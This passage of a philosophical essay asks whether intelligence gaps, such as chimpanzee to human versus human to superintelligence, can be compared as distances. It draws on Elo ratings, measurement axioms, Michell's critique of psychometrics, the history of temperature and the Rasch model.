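In both leagues, Ann beats Ben 70% of the time and Cara beats Dan 60% of the time, so Ann's lead over Ben is larger than Cara's lead over Dan. If these leads are distances, adding the distance from Ben to Cara to each one shows that Ann's lead over Cara must be larger than Ben's lead over Dan. This holds in the first league, which follows Elo's formula and where Ann beats Cara 78% of the time and Ben beats Dan 69% of the time. In the second league the figures are 72% and 80%, so no ratings can represent its leads as distances. The second league still has a consistent order, because each player usually beats everyone below them and does better against weaker opponents than against stronger ones.

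Debreu's other condition is a version of solvability, which the axioms for difference structures also include. If a player wins 80 percent of games against one opponent and 60 percent against another, then for every rate in between there must be an opponent against whom the player wins at exactly that rate. No finite league satisfies this. Ryan reports a proof by the logician Dana Scott that the quadruple condition alone is not sufficient, so a small league that satisfies it might still have no ratings that fit its win rates.

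The quadruple condition is weaker than Elo's assumption. Suppose that Ann beats Ben and Ben beats Cara 99 percent of the time, but the organisers now let a coin toss decide half of all games. The two win rates fall to 74.5 percent, and Ann beats Cara about 75 percent of the time. Elo's formula would predict nearly 90 percent from the new win rates. The coin tosses keep all the win rates in the same order, so the quadruple condition still holds if it held before. A curve that accounted for the coin tosses would recover the original distances.

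Several popular models of choice fail the condition. *Time will tell* (2018) traces economists' probit and logit models, which correspond to Thurstone's simplest case and Elo's formula, back to Debreu's representation. However, according to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), some of the best-known alternatives give an order but no difference scale. One is the more general version of Thurstone's model, which allows unequal spreads and correlations.

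### Carlsen, the median player and the random mover

A long exchange on the forum LessWrong about Yudkowsky's line centred on chess ratings. The person who started it thought that in many fields the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. They estimated that in chess, the gap between the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a "dumb human".

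A commenter answered with rough estimates of chess ratings, giving 2850 for Carlsen, 1000 for the median person who plays chess, and 0 for someone who moves at random, as a stand-in for the weakest human. The commenter warned that the zero could be off by a couple of hundred points. On these figures, the upper gap, from the median player to Carlsen, is 1850 points, which is 1.85 times the lower gap of 1000 points between the random mover and the median player.

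The first writer converted the same ratings into odds. A lead of 1,850 points means odds of about 42,000 to 1, and a lead of 1,000 points means about 316 to 1. Measured this way, the upper gap is about 133 times as large as the lower.

The commenter replied that gaps drawn side by side have to add. Someone as far above the median player as that player is above the random mover would have a rating of 2000, and someone the same distance higher again would have 3000 and would beat Carlsen. So the gap between the median player and Carlsen is less than twice the lower gap, although the first writer calls it more than 100 times as large. The commenter also noted that if the odds across two adjacent gaps are 2 and 200, the odds across both are 400, whereas lengths of 2 and 200 on a line would total 202.

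This is a good argument against using odds in a picture like Yudkowsky's, where readers naturally add up lengths. The figure of 133 is the odds for a lead of 850 points, the amount by which one gap exceeds the other. It also depends on the format of the contest. Suppose two players play pairs of games until one of them wins both games of a pair. The odds of winning such a match are the square of the odds of winning a game, so 133 becomes about 17,800, although the players' skill is unchanged. The ratio of log-odds is still 1.85.

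Either way, the result depends on the estimates. The commenter guessed that if everyone spent a month playing casually before being tested, the median might be 800, which would make the upper gap about 2.6 times the lower in log-odds. The ratio of odds would be about 1,300. "Under twice" is therefore too precise for such rough numbers, but the log-odds figure rises by less than half, while the odds figure grows tenfold.

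Someone who prefers odds could measure gaps by subtracting Bradley–Terry strengths instead of ratings, which can reverse the answer to the gap claim. Suppose that a random mover, a median player and a machine have ratings of 0, 1000 and 1500. In ratings, the upper gap is half the lower. The corresponding strengths are 1, about 316 and about 5,620, so in strengths the upper gap is nearly 17 times the lower. But on this scale, a player who beats the random mover in 64 percent of games is less than one unit above it, while a player who beats the median player equally often is about 246 units above them. Ratios of strengths fit the win rates well, but differences between strengths do not correspond to win rates, so anyone who takes win rates as the evidence for the size of a gap should subtract ratings.

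The commenter also doubted that any underlying quantity exists for ratings to measure, and noted that odds need not multiply from one pair of players to the next. Thurstone took a similar view of his own scale, which he called "at best an artificial construct". He still thought experiments could test it, because positions based on comparisons with one sample should agree with those based on comparisons with another.

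That seems right for a claim about chess. If the win rates pass such tests, a comparison of two rating gaps is a claim about who beats whom, and it is true or false whether or not there is a quantity of chess ability in players' heads. A claim about intelligence would also require showing that distances in one game match distances in others. The commenter also mentioned measuring chess players by how long they take to find a sound new opening move, and expected Carlsen to be at least 100 times better than the median player by that measure.

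Chess also shows that the gap claim can be true or false depending on which human H is. The commenter cited an estimate of about 3620 for the program Stockfish 15, on a scale that nobody had carefully matched to human ratings. If the random mover stands in for the chimpanzee and the median player for humans, the upper gap is 2,620 points and the lower gap is 1,000, so the claim is true. With Carlsen as H, the upper gap is 770 points and the lower gap is 2,850, so the claim is false.

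### Order without distances

Bertrand and colleagues test whether real games have the structure that Elo's formula assumes. They begin with three imaginary players. The first beats each of the other two with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. If γ and δ are both above one half, the players have a clear order.

If γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95, the first player averages 1.10 points in one game against each of the others, and the second averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. The best-fitting ratings reproduce these totals, so they rank the second player highest and wrongly predict that he would usually beat the first. Using a different curve to convert rating differences into win probabilities would not help. The first player does equally well against both opponents, so any difference scale would put those two at the same point, even though the second beats the third 95 percent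 of the time.

Their alternative gives each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The log-odds that one player beats another are the difference in their strengths multiplied by both consistencies. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses more reliably to stronger ones. They can add more pairs of numbers to describe games with cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

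They tested the models by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. On artificial games that fit Elo's formula, Elo ratings predicted the hidden results almost perfectly. On an equal blend of such a game and a cyclic one, their typical error was about 19 percentage points. Using one pair of numbers per player barely improved on that, and using two pairs cut the error to about 5 points. They also tested the models on results from computer programs playing real games, including Go, Blotto and a simple form of poker. Their method predicted the hidden results better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in cyclic games such as Blotto. They could not explain why the extra numbers did not help in Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor.

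The human data came from more than 4.7 million chess games on the website Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. Among pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times, the fitted numbers put all the players in a single order. StarCraft players seemed to fit a single order less well, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The new method could predict StarCraft results better than Elo, but its advantage was smaller than on the programs' games.

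This is strong evidence that some games have an order but no additive ratings. It is weaker evidence about chess, since every player in the Lichess data was rated at least 2200. Elo's formula could be nearly right within that narrow range but badly wrong over the almost 3,000 points between a player who moves at random and Carlsen.

It might seem that the strengths in the better model could replace ratings in the gap claim. They cannot, because different sets of strengths predict exactly the same results:

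| | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: strength | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First version: consistency | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second version: strength | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Second version: consistency | 1 | 2 | 9 |

In both versions, the human beats the chimpanzee 73 percent of the time, the machine beats the human 95 percent of the time, and the machine beats the chimpanzee 99.8 percent of the time. In the first version, the two gaps in strength are equal. In the second, the gap between the machine and the human is a third of the gap between the human and the chimpanzee. Bertrand and colleagues select one version by requiring the two lists of numbers behind the strengths and consistencies to be orthogonal, but no game result could be evidence for that version over the others. The extra number improves the predictions, but the scale no longer has equal intervals.

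### When one side always wins

Comparing humans and chimpanzees this way has a more basic problem. If one side wins every game, its win rate is 100 percent and the log-odds are infinite. If a person beats a chimpanzee 1,000 times in a row, we can conclude only that the gap between them is probably more than about 1,000 points. If a superintelligence then beats the person 1,000 times in a row, the gap between those two is also probably more than about 1,000 points. Both figures are lower limits, so we can't use them to determine which gap is larger.

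Ryan gives the example of a contest in which nobody's chance of winning can exceed 75 percent. One strong player beats another 55 percent of the time, so there is a gap between them, but each beats a much weaker third player exactly 75 percent of the time. Win rates against the third player therefore put both strong players the same distance above him, although one is further away. The same problem arises in contests that one side always wins, because win rates can't exceed 100 percent. Ryan notes that some theorists require differences to match win rates only where neither side is certain to win. This makes the theory consistent but leaves the gap between humans and chimpanzees unmeasured.

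Lopsided matches are poor evidence even before they reach the limit. One more win in 100 games would raise a player's estimated lead by 7 points if the player had won 55, but by 122 points if the player had won 98. Thurstone gave very one-sided results less weight for the same reason. He expected his scale to be consistent only among samples "within the confusing range", where observers sometimes judge the same pair differently on different occasions. By the commenter's figures, a player making random moves would score about one point against Carlsen in 13 million games.

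Chess players solve this problem with a chain. Carlsen plays people slightly weaker than himself, they play others who are weaker still, and so on down to beginners. With steps of 100 points, fewer than 30 players would connect him to a random mover, and the better player in each match would win only about 64 percent of the time. Chance errors in the steps partly cancel out, but errors from a wrong formula may all go in the same direction, in which case an error of 5 points per step would add up to more than 140 points over the whole chain.

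A chain from chimpanzees to humans would have to cross the range between them, which no living species fills, and it would need a game that a chimpanzee can play. At chess, a chimpanzee and a mouse would presumably both do about as well as a program that moves at random, so all three would end up together at the bottom. The lower gap would then measure how far people are from playing at random, which has little to do with chimpanzees.

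The game must also allow better play than humans can manage. Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against them, so the upper gap in that game is zero. If a game involves chance or limits how well anyone can play, a superintelligence might play as well as possible and still rank only slightly above humans. The choice of game therefore partly determines whether the gap claim holds.

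AI systems could fill the missing levels. Programmers can weaken a chess program by limiting how far ahead it looks or by making it play some moves at random, and can produce as many levels as a chain requires. Programs of graded strength could connect chimpanzees, people and machines in a game that all three can play, such as a version of the numeral memory task. The chain would end at the strongest existing program, so any superintelligence beyond it would still have no rating.

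A program that plays brilliantly half the time and randomly the other half might rank between chimpanzees and humans without resembling anything that evolved between them. But comparing two chains of different design would test the distances. One chain could use programs that look only a few moves ahead, and the other programs that make random mistakes. If both chains put the same number of points between the chimpanzee and the human, the gap would not depend on the chain, as Elo's formula requires. If one chain made the gap 1,000 points and the other 2,000, the lower gap would have no single size to compare with the upper gap.

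## Whether mental abilities are quantities at all

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that mental abilities may not be quantities. If they aren't, there is no distance between two minds for a game or test to measure. So if two well-built chains of programs disagreed about the distance from chimpanzees to humans, trying another game might not settle the disagreement.

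### Michell's case

Michell's (1997) argument in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* starts from a definition of measurement as estimating the ratio between one magnitude of an attribute and a unit of the same attribute. A table is 1.5 metres long because its length has the ratio 1.5 to the length of a metre. Such ratios exist only if the attribute is a quantity, which Michell defines by five conditions based on Hölder's. Any two magnitudes are either equal or differ by a third magnitude of the same attribute. Magnitudes can be added in any order and grouping with the same result, as the lengths of joined rods can. Between any two magnitudes there is another, and the series has no breaks.

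These conditions apply to lengths rather than to the rods that have them. Campbell required an operation that joins the objects themselves, but Michell doesn't, since temperature and density are quantities even though joining two warm bodies does not make a hot one. On his view, the fact that ten chimpanzees together are not as intelligent as a human does not show whether intelligence is a quantity. That depends on whether amounts of intelligence add up. If they did, the difference in intelligence between a chimpanzee and a human would itself be an amount of intelligence.

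The second premise is that an attribute need not have this structure, so the claim that it is a quantity is a hypothesis about the world that may be false. Researchers who want to measure an attribute must therefore first find out whether it is a quantity, which Michell calls the scientific task. They can then take on the instrumental task, which is to build a procedure that estimates its magnitudes. Michell accepts indirect evidence for the scientific task, because the evidence that temperature and density are quantities is entirely indirect.

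The third premise is that psychologists went straight to the second job. Michell looked up definitions of measurement in 44 books in the psychology library of a European university, published between the early 1950s and the early 1990s. Like Stevens, 39 of them defined measurement as assigning one sort of thing, typically numbers or numerals, to another according to a rule. None of the 44 mentioned anything like the estimation of ratios. By Stevens's definition, a tester who follows a scoring rule is already measuring, so the question of whether intelligence has the right structure never arises. In *Is psychometrics pathological science?*, Michell (2008) says that psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, hardly recognise that they rely on a hypothesis at all. He blames the ideological and economic benefits of looking like a quantitative science.

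The textbooks are good evidence of what psychologists taught, but a definition in an introductory chapter doesn't show what researchers would say if questioned closely. What they believed hardly matters for the claim about intelligence gaps, because intelligence could be a quantity even if psychologists had bad motives and never checked whether it was.

### From "more" to "how much"

Michell's fourth premise bears directly on the gap claim. His paper *The psychometricians' fallacy* (2009) gives that name to the inference that an attribute is a quantity because its degrees are ordered. He thinks most of the founders of psychometrics made this inference. The paper argues that quantitative structure amounts to an ordering of the differences between degrees that also satisfies several conditions from the theory of conjoint measurement. Like the axioms for difference structures, these include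 solvability and the Archimedean condition. An ordering of the degrees alone does not show that the differences are ordered or that these conditions hold.

Some distinguished thinkers have inferred that anything that can be greater or less must be a quantity. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote in 1899 that the idea that "more" might not involve quantity was too startling to discuss. The psychologist Edward Thorndike taught that "whatever exists at all exists in some amount". Against them, Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, lists things that people rank without supposing that they have amounts, such as the rigor of arguments, the romance of songs and the security of prisons. Adding a wall to a fenced prison might make it more secure, and adding guards might make it more secure still, but it is not obvious that the wall and the guards each add an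 amount of the same thing.

Michell traces part of the temptation to treat mental abilities as quantities to a metaphor that the philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century. Hume wrote that "any great difference in the degrees of any quality is called a distance". The word "gap" uses the same metaphor, as does a drawing of a line with a chimp and Einstein marked on it.

This changes what it means to say that intelligence is only ordinal. Someone can know that one crowd was bigger than another without knowing how much bigger, even though both crowds have a definite size. Researchers who call a scale ordinal often mean something like this. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, points out that this kind of ignorance is possible only if the attribute is a quantity. If intelligence itself is ordinal, there are no distances between minds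 to know. The earlier proof about order showed that a ranking leaves the gap claim undecided, and if Michell is right, no further evidence could decide it.

### Steps that differ in kind

Michell draws on a remark by Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who created the first intelligence scale, to explain how there can be more and less of something without any fact about how much more. Binet (1905) begins *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* by saying that the aim is to measure a child's intellectual capacity. But he also says there that the scale does not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can. They form "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for Americans, underlined this phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" next to it.

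Michell thinks that Binet was drawing on a French dispute about Fechner's attempt to measure sensations. The mathematician Jules Tannery had argued that a growing sensation of heat does not simply become more of the same, because at some point it begins to involve pain. Michell calls such an attribute a heterogeneous order. Its degrees can be ranked because they are all degrees of one attribute, but the differences between them cannot be ranked because they are of different kinds. Differences in length, such as those between 1 and 2 centimetres and between 2 and 4 centimetres, vary only in size.

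One of Michell's illustrations, which Larroulet Philippi discusses at length, is a scale of how independently old people live. It lists twelve activities in roughly the order people tend to lose them, from climbing stairs to bowel control. Someone who can do everything another person can, and at least one thing more, is more independent. But he says that the step from needing help on the stairs to managing them is neither larger than, smaller than, nor equal to the step from needing help in the bath to washing alone. In his view, independence is a set of different abilities, not something people have in various amounts.

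He says the same of mathematical ability. The knowledge and skills a student needs to move from easy problems to moderately hard ones differ from those she needs to move from moderately hard problems to very hard ones. A test that places the three levels on one scale therefore ranks states of mind that differ in kind.

Immanuel Kant gave the example of the concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal. Each includes the next, so they have an order. But what distinguishes humans from other primates differs in kind from what distinguishes primates from other mammals, and neither difference includes the other. Michell infers that the two differences have no order, and that some hierarchies are therefore heterogeneous.

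Kant's series shows that heterogeneous orders exist, but not that intelligence is one of them. The series ranks concepts by how specific they are, and a superintelligence is not a more specific kind of human. Suppose that humans have all the abilities of chimpanzees plus language and arithmetic, and that a superintelligence has all the abilities of humans plus some that no human has. Then chimpanzees clearly rank below humans, and humans below the superintelligence. But if intelligence is nothing more than these abilities, the lower gap consists of language and arithmetic, the upper gap consists of something else, and there is no fact about which is larger. Counting the new abilities wouldn't help, since language could count as one ability or as fifty. We can say only that the whole gap from chimpanzees to the superintelligence includes both of these gaps, which follows from the order alone.

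Michell's position does not support the earlier ranking of language above any amount of memory. If the step to language and the step to superintelligence differ in kind, neither can be called larger than the other.

Michell's position also affects arguments that treat each improvement as an increase in the same thing. If people at different levels of an ability have different kinds of skill, he says, different causal laws apply to them, and training that helps at one level may do nothing at another. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence depends on each rise in intelligence bringing a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. In a heterogeneous order, there would be no reason to expect one such law to hold at every level.

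### Collections and causes

Michell warns that differences in kind between minds need not be differences in kind in intelligence. As temperature rises, ice becomes water and water becomes steam. These states differ in kind, but the steps in temperature differ only in size, because whether something is solid or liquid also depends on other properties. Similarly, humans talk and chimpanzees do not, but there could still be a single quantity of intelligence, of which only humans have enough for language. To conclude that intelligence itself differs in kind, Michell also needs the claim that intelligence is just the collection of abilities, with nothing behind them.

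The philosopher of science Larroulet Philippi disputes this claim in the most thorough reply to the argument. Many psychometricians think of an ability as a theoretical property that causes people to pass or fail particular questions. The skills in a test are then symptoms of that property, and one quantity can have very different symptoms, as temperature does when water freezes or turns to steam. The property may also have different causes in different cases. One animal may be fitter because it has longer legs and another because it sees better, but biologists still compare their fitness. By the same reasoning, a brain and a computer could each have some amount of the same intelligence even though nothing inside them is alike.

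He also objects that Michell's description implies too much. If an ability is a collection of skills, then two students who each have a skill the other lacks are unranked, as under the Strong Pareto Rule, so mathematical ability is not even ordinal. The same goes for chimpanzees and humans if Ayumu's memory for numerals, or a talent for choosing a path through the trees, is a real advantage over people. Michell's conception would then imply that H is not above C, regardless of how gaps are compared.

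This is a serious problem for Michell, and the obvious repair, ignoring a few stray skills, requires deciding which skills count. But the reply shows only that someone can coherently suppose that intelligence is a hidden quantity, and supposing this requires no evidence. Michell objects that after decades of research nobody has described such a cause except by its effects, as when psychologists define mathematical ability as whatever produces mathematical behaviour. He adds that nobody knows whether some general property of people's thinking contributes to their performance on all intellectual tasks. Larroulet Philippi largely agrees about the present state of the evidence. He says that the optimists' position makes sense only as part of a programme that tests specific quantitative theories, and that critics who know the field say few researchers run such a programme.

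### The shape of error

Psychometricians reply that they do test their theories. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede that Michell is right about the older approach, classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average they would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the test. Every test has such an average, whatever it tests, so no result could count against the theory.

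Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend item response theory, the dominant approach in modern psychometrics. Its models assume that each person has a position on a latent trait, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on this position and on the question. One version, the Rasch model, uses the same formula as chess ratings and treats each question as an opponent. These models predict patterns of answers, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh say that researchers regularly reject models that fail. A failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The trait might not be a quantity, there might be two traits, or the curve relating the trait to the chance of a correct answer might have the wrong shape. They argue that this doesn't make psychometrics any more pathological than the rest of science, because scientists never test a hypothesis entirely alone, a point known as the Quine–Duhem thesis.

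They also argue against Michell from his own belief that quantities exist whether or not anyone measures them. If that is true, they say, a trait can be a quantity even if the answers to test questions do not fit together additively. One question might be harder than another for bright people but easier for everyone else, because bright people look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. The questions would then fail the tests of conjoint measurement even though the trait was quantitative. Passing these tests therefore cannot define a quantity, though it can be evidence of one.

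In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) replies that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models. He checked what six textbooks on item response models suggest when a model fails to fit. They list several possible causes, but never that the trait might not be a quantity. On Duhem's point that hypotheses cannot be tested in isolation, Michell argues that an experimenter who is confident of the other assumptions can test the remaining one. He sees no sign that psychometricians ever treat the assumption that the trait is a quantity as open to doubt.

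He also does not accept a good fit as evidence that a trait is a quantity. He once built a set of attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's responses almost perfectly fitted one of Coombs's models, which is based on ideal points on a line. Test questions derived from the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of development, which ranks stages without measuring them, have fitted the Rasch model. The scale of independence in old age reportedly fits it too. If data from ordered stages can fit these models, a good fit does little to show that a trait is more than ordered.

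His most interesting argument is that all the information about distance in these models comes from the shape they assume for the distribution of random errors. In the models, a person's performance on an occasion is her ability plus a random error, and she answers correctly if the total exceeds the difficulty of the question. Without the error, a correct answer would show only that her ability exceeded the difficulty, which is a fact about order.

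Suppose three people answer a question correctly 50, 75 and 98 percent of the time. If errors follow a normal curve, the distance from the second person to the third is about twice the distance from the first to the second. With the Rasch model's curve, it is about two and a half times. If all errors up to some limit are equally likely, the upper distance is slightly smaller than the lower one, at 23 units against 25. The same percentages therefore give different gaps under each assumption. Michell accepts that the answers to many questions could give better evidence about the gaps, provided they pass a series of tests from conjoint measurement, but he says that psychometricians derive what they want most, measurements, from what they know least about, the distribution of errors.

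On the narrow question, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since they agree that nobody has tested the quantity hypothesis on its own. Michell has the stronger argument about fit. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a theory may postulate a hidden quantity before anyone can prove it exists. For a realist, who thinks that intelligence exists independently of tests, the gap claim could therefore be true even if no one ever constructed a scale. It would then be a guess about a hidden quantity, and item response models could turn it into a finding only if chimpanzees, humans and a superintelligence answered overlapping sets of questions.

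### An objection to the question itself

Both sides assume that "Is intelligence a quantity?" is a sensible question with an unknown answer. Franz (2022), in *"Are psychological attributes quantitative?" is not an empirical question*, denies this. Drawing on Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, who accuse neuroscientists of conceptual confusion, he argues that nobody can state the question in concrete terms without going beyond what language can meaningfully express. He thinks Michell, who accuses psychologists of ignoring a hypothesis, doesn't go far enough. He says the same of Guenter Trendler, who holds that we cannot, even in principle, discover whether psychological phenomena are quantities.

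Whether length is a quantity depends on how rods behave when someone joins them. Franz's challenge is to say something equally concrete about intelligence. Michell has a partial reply, because the tests of conjoint measurement concern only who answers which questions correctly, and anyone can state them. But this reply covers only the test questions. Franz's critics would still have to explain whether the pattern of answers reveals the structure of intelligence or only that of the test.

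If, as Franz argues, it makes no sense to ask whether intelligence comes in amounts, it also makes no sense to say that one difference in intelligence exceeds another. Franz would call the gap claim meaningless in a more ordinary sense of the word than the one Suppes and Zinnes use.

### What temperature had

The strongest reason for optimism is that people once made similar objections about temperature. Medieval followers of Aristotle argued that two warm bodies, unlike two lengths, do not add up to a greater one when put together. They concluded that each degree of heat was a separate quality. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. Measurements of temperature were then ordinal, as measurements of intelligence are now, but there is now an absolute scale for temperature.

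The philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* describes how temperature became measurable. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* summarises Chang's question as what people had to stabilise before they could put a number on "how hot". For example, they had to learn how air pressure and the choice of flask affected their instruments. Confidence that temperature was a quantity grew as different instruments and theories came to support one another, and no single experiment proved it. Psychologists have found this history encouraging, and *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016), by Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen, draws parallels between measurement in psychology and the measurement of temperature.

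The philosopher David Sherry argues in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) that the Scottish chemist Joseph Black's work, from around 1760, did much to make it possible to tell a true thermometer from a thermoscope. Black separated temperature from heat and introduced the ideas of heat capacity, the amount of heat a body needs to warm by one degree, and latent heat, which melts ice without making it warmer. Heat can therefore be measured without a thermometer, by weighing the ice it melts. An iron block that cools from 40 degrees Celsius to 0 melts about twice as much ice as the same block cooling from 20 to 0. If someone squared the readings, the first drop would be 1,600 and the second 400, and temperature differences would no longer be proportional to the heat released. The argument assumes that the iron's heat capacity is about the same throughout,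 but physicists could check that assumption against other materials and methods.

In the mid-nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the thermodynamics of ideal heat engines to define temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular material. If such an engine takes 4 units of heat from a boiler, turns 1 into work and releases 3 into a river, the absolute temperatures of the boiler and the river are in the ratio 4 to 3. Any ideal engine running between the same two temperatures gives the same ratio, whatever it is made of.

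A comparable theory of intelligence would need laws that connect differences in intelligence to some other quantity, and those laws would have to hold for chimpanzees, humans and machines. The obvious candidate for the quantity being measured is general ability, the factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. But Spearman related it to test scores, whose spacing is itself in dispute, and he had no independent measure comparable to the amount of ice that heat melts. Larroulet Philippi finds that most human attributes lack this kind of detailed quantitative theory.

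He thinks earthquakes are a better model than temperature, because seismologists, like psychologists, study complex events that they cannot easily experiment on. Before Charles Richter, people graded earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, which is the kind of scale Michell calls heterogeneous. In 1935, Richter proposed to define an earthquake's size by its effect on one kind of seismometer, after allowing for distance and other influences. This definition could have failed, because it required stations in different places to give the same earthquake the same size, and the ratio between the traces of two earthquakes to stay the same at every distance.

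Lexile, an American programme that measures reading, follows a similar plan. It predicts how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, then checks whether easy and hard texts give a reader the same score. Larroulet Philippi calls this kind of work exceptional in the human sciences, but doesn't claim that Lexile has succeeded. Even if it succeeded completely, its scale would apply only to readers, so it couldn't measure chimpanzees.

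Measuring a superintelligence raises a further problem, which also arose in the history of heat. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the temperatures of furnaces, far beyond the reach of ordinary thermometers, from how much pieces of clay shrank. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book list the objections, including that nobody had reason to think clay shrinks evenly with temperature. His critics had other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, but each was as poorly established as his. The main reason to prefer them was that they agreed with one another. Even in the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault's careful comparisons of air thermometers went up to only about 340 degrees Celsius. Numbers for a superintelligence would likewise lie beyond the range of established methods, and several independent methods would have to agree before anyone had much reason to trust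 them.

The precedent of temperature also gives some reason to doubt that science will vindicate the gap claim. A steel railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and physicists chose to rely on thermometers rather than touch. A mature theory of intelligence might similarly measure something other than what Yudkowsky and Hofstadter had in mind.

The case of temperature shows that an attribute that begins as a mere ranking need not remain one. But it is weak evidence about whether any other attribute will prove to be a quantity, since people tell the story because it ended well. Michell likewise says that the success with temperature doesn't show that every concept with degrees is a quantity. Sherry leaves it to psychologists to decide whether comparing their achievements with Black's is encouraging.

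### Critics without a common theory

Michell, a critic of psychometrics, praises Suppes, Luce and their colleagues for taking the structure of attributes seriously, and his preferred tests come from their work. But his *Representational measurement theory: Is its number up?* (2020) rejects their view that measuring is mapping observed relations onto numbers. He traces this view to nineteenth-century mathematicians who wanted their subject to be independent of its applications, and says that Stevens later used it to endorse psychology's ambitions. Michell thinks that ratios between magnitudes exist in the world before anyone measures them. Borsboom and Mellenbergh thought it inconsistent for someone with this view to rely on the axioms of conjoint measurement. Michell can reasonably answer that the axioms provide evidence about an attribute without defining measurement.

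Trendler takes a different approach in his paper "Conjoint measurement undone". Its abstract, quoted in a 2019 statistics blog post, *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, contrasts conjoint measurement, which starts from order, with the classical theory, in which fundamental measurement requires physical addition. Michell, Trendler and Franz therefore disagree about whether evidence of order could ever reveal a quantity, and about whether the question makes sense. Philosophers of measurement are also divided. *Beyond the metrological viewpoint* (2020), which defends the representational theory in part, says that the theory is no longer the central paradigm in their field.

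The gap claim doesn't depend on some of Michell's premises. It doesn't need his definition of measurement, because two differences can be compared without expressing a mind as a ratio to a unit. It also doesn't need the full structure of a quantity. If the step from H to S could be compared with the step from C to H, the claim would be true or false, however disorderly the other steps were. Psychologists' reasons for adopting Stevens's definition don't affect the claim either.

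The claim fails if the other two premises are both true, namely that order does not determine distances and that the steps between these minds differ in kind. The first is secure. The second depends on whether a single property underlies the abilities that separate the three minds, and neither side has identified such a property or shown that none exists. If Michell is right about the second premise, Hofstadter's reply to Yudkowsky fails along with the diagram, because "way off on the right" also describes a distance.

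## The Rasch model's claim to equal intervals

Some test makers who use the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, think it already gives them the equal-interval scores that Michell says psychology lacks. If they are right, we could settle the gap claim by subtracting scores, provided that chimpanzees, humans and a superintelligence answered enough of the same questions.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

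The model gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. The chance that the person answers the question correctly is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, θ − b. A person whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. The chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. Chess ratings work the same way, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

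It follows that two people's log-odds differ by the same amount on every question. Suppose Ann has an ability of 1 and Ben has an ability of 0. On easy questions, with a difficulty of −2, they score 95 and 88 percent, so Ann leads by 7 points. On questions with a difficulty of 0, they score 73 and 50 percent, so she leads by 23. Her lead in ability is 1 in both cases. The manual *Psychometric Approach*, which describes a set of children's tests, calls this property invariant measurement. It lets testers compare children who answered different questions.

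Benjamin Wright, an American advocate of the model, wrote *S. S. Stevens Revisited* partly to promote it. He argues that a count of correct answers is only ordinal, because questions differ in difficulty. The Rasch model, he says, turns such answers into an interval scale. He wants one because he thinks it is almost impossible to think quantitatively without equal steps. That explains why a tester would want such a scale, but it is not evidence that the model provides one.

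### Trading ability against difficulty

The main argument relies on additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964). It covers cases where two factors combine to produce an effect and an observer can only rank the combined effects. Testers cannot lay abilities end to end like rods, but they can see whether an easier question makes up for a weaker student, and so compare steps in ability with steps in difficulty.

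Here are three imaginary students and three questions. The entries are the percentage of attempts on which each student succeeds.

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student | 62 | 38 | 18 |
| Average student | 79 | 57 | 33 |
| Strong student | 88 | 73 | 50 |

The weak student scores 38 percent on the medium question and the average student scores 33 on the hard one, so switching from the hard question to the medium one more than makes up for the difference between these two students. The average student scores 79 on the easy question and the strong student scores 73 on the medium one, so switching from medium to easy more than makes up for the difference between those two. Switching from hard to easy should then make up for the whole difference between the weak student and the strong one. It does, because the weak student scores 62 on the easy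 question and the strong student scores 50 on the hard one.

This check is called double cancellation because the average student and the medium question cancel out. A table can fail it even if stronger students beat weaker ones on every question and every student does worse on harder questions. This would happen if the strong student scored 65 on the hard question. Then 62 would be less than 65, and no abilities and difficulties could reproduce the order of the nine entries by addition or subtraction.

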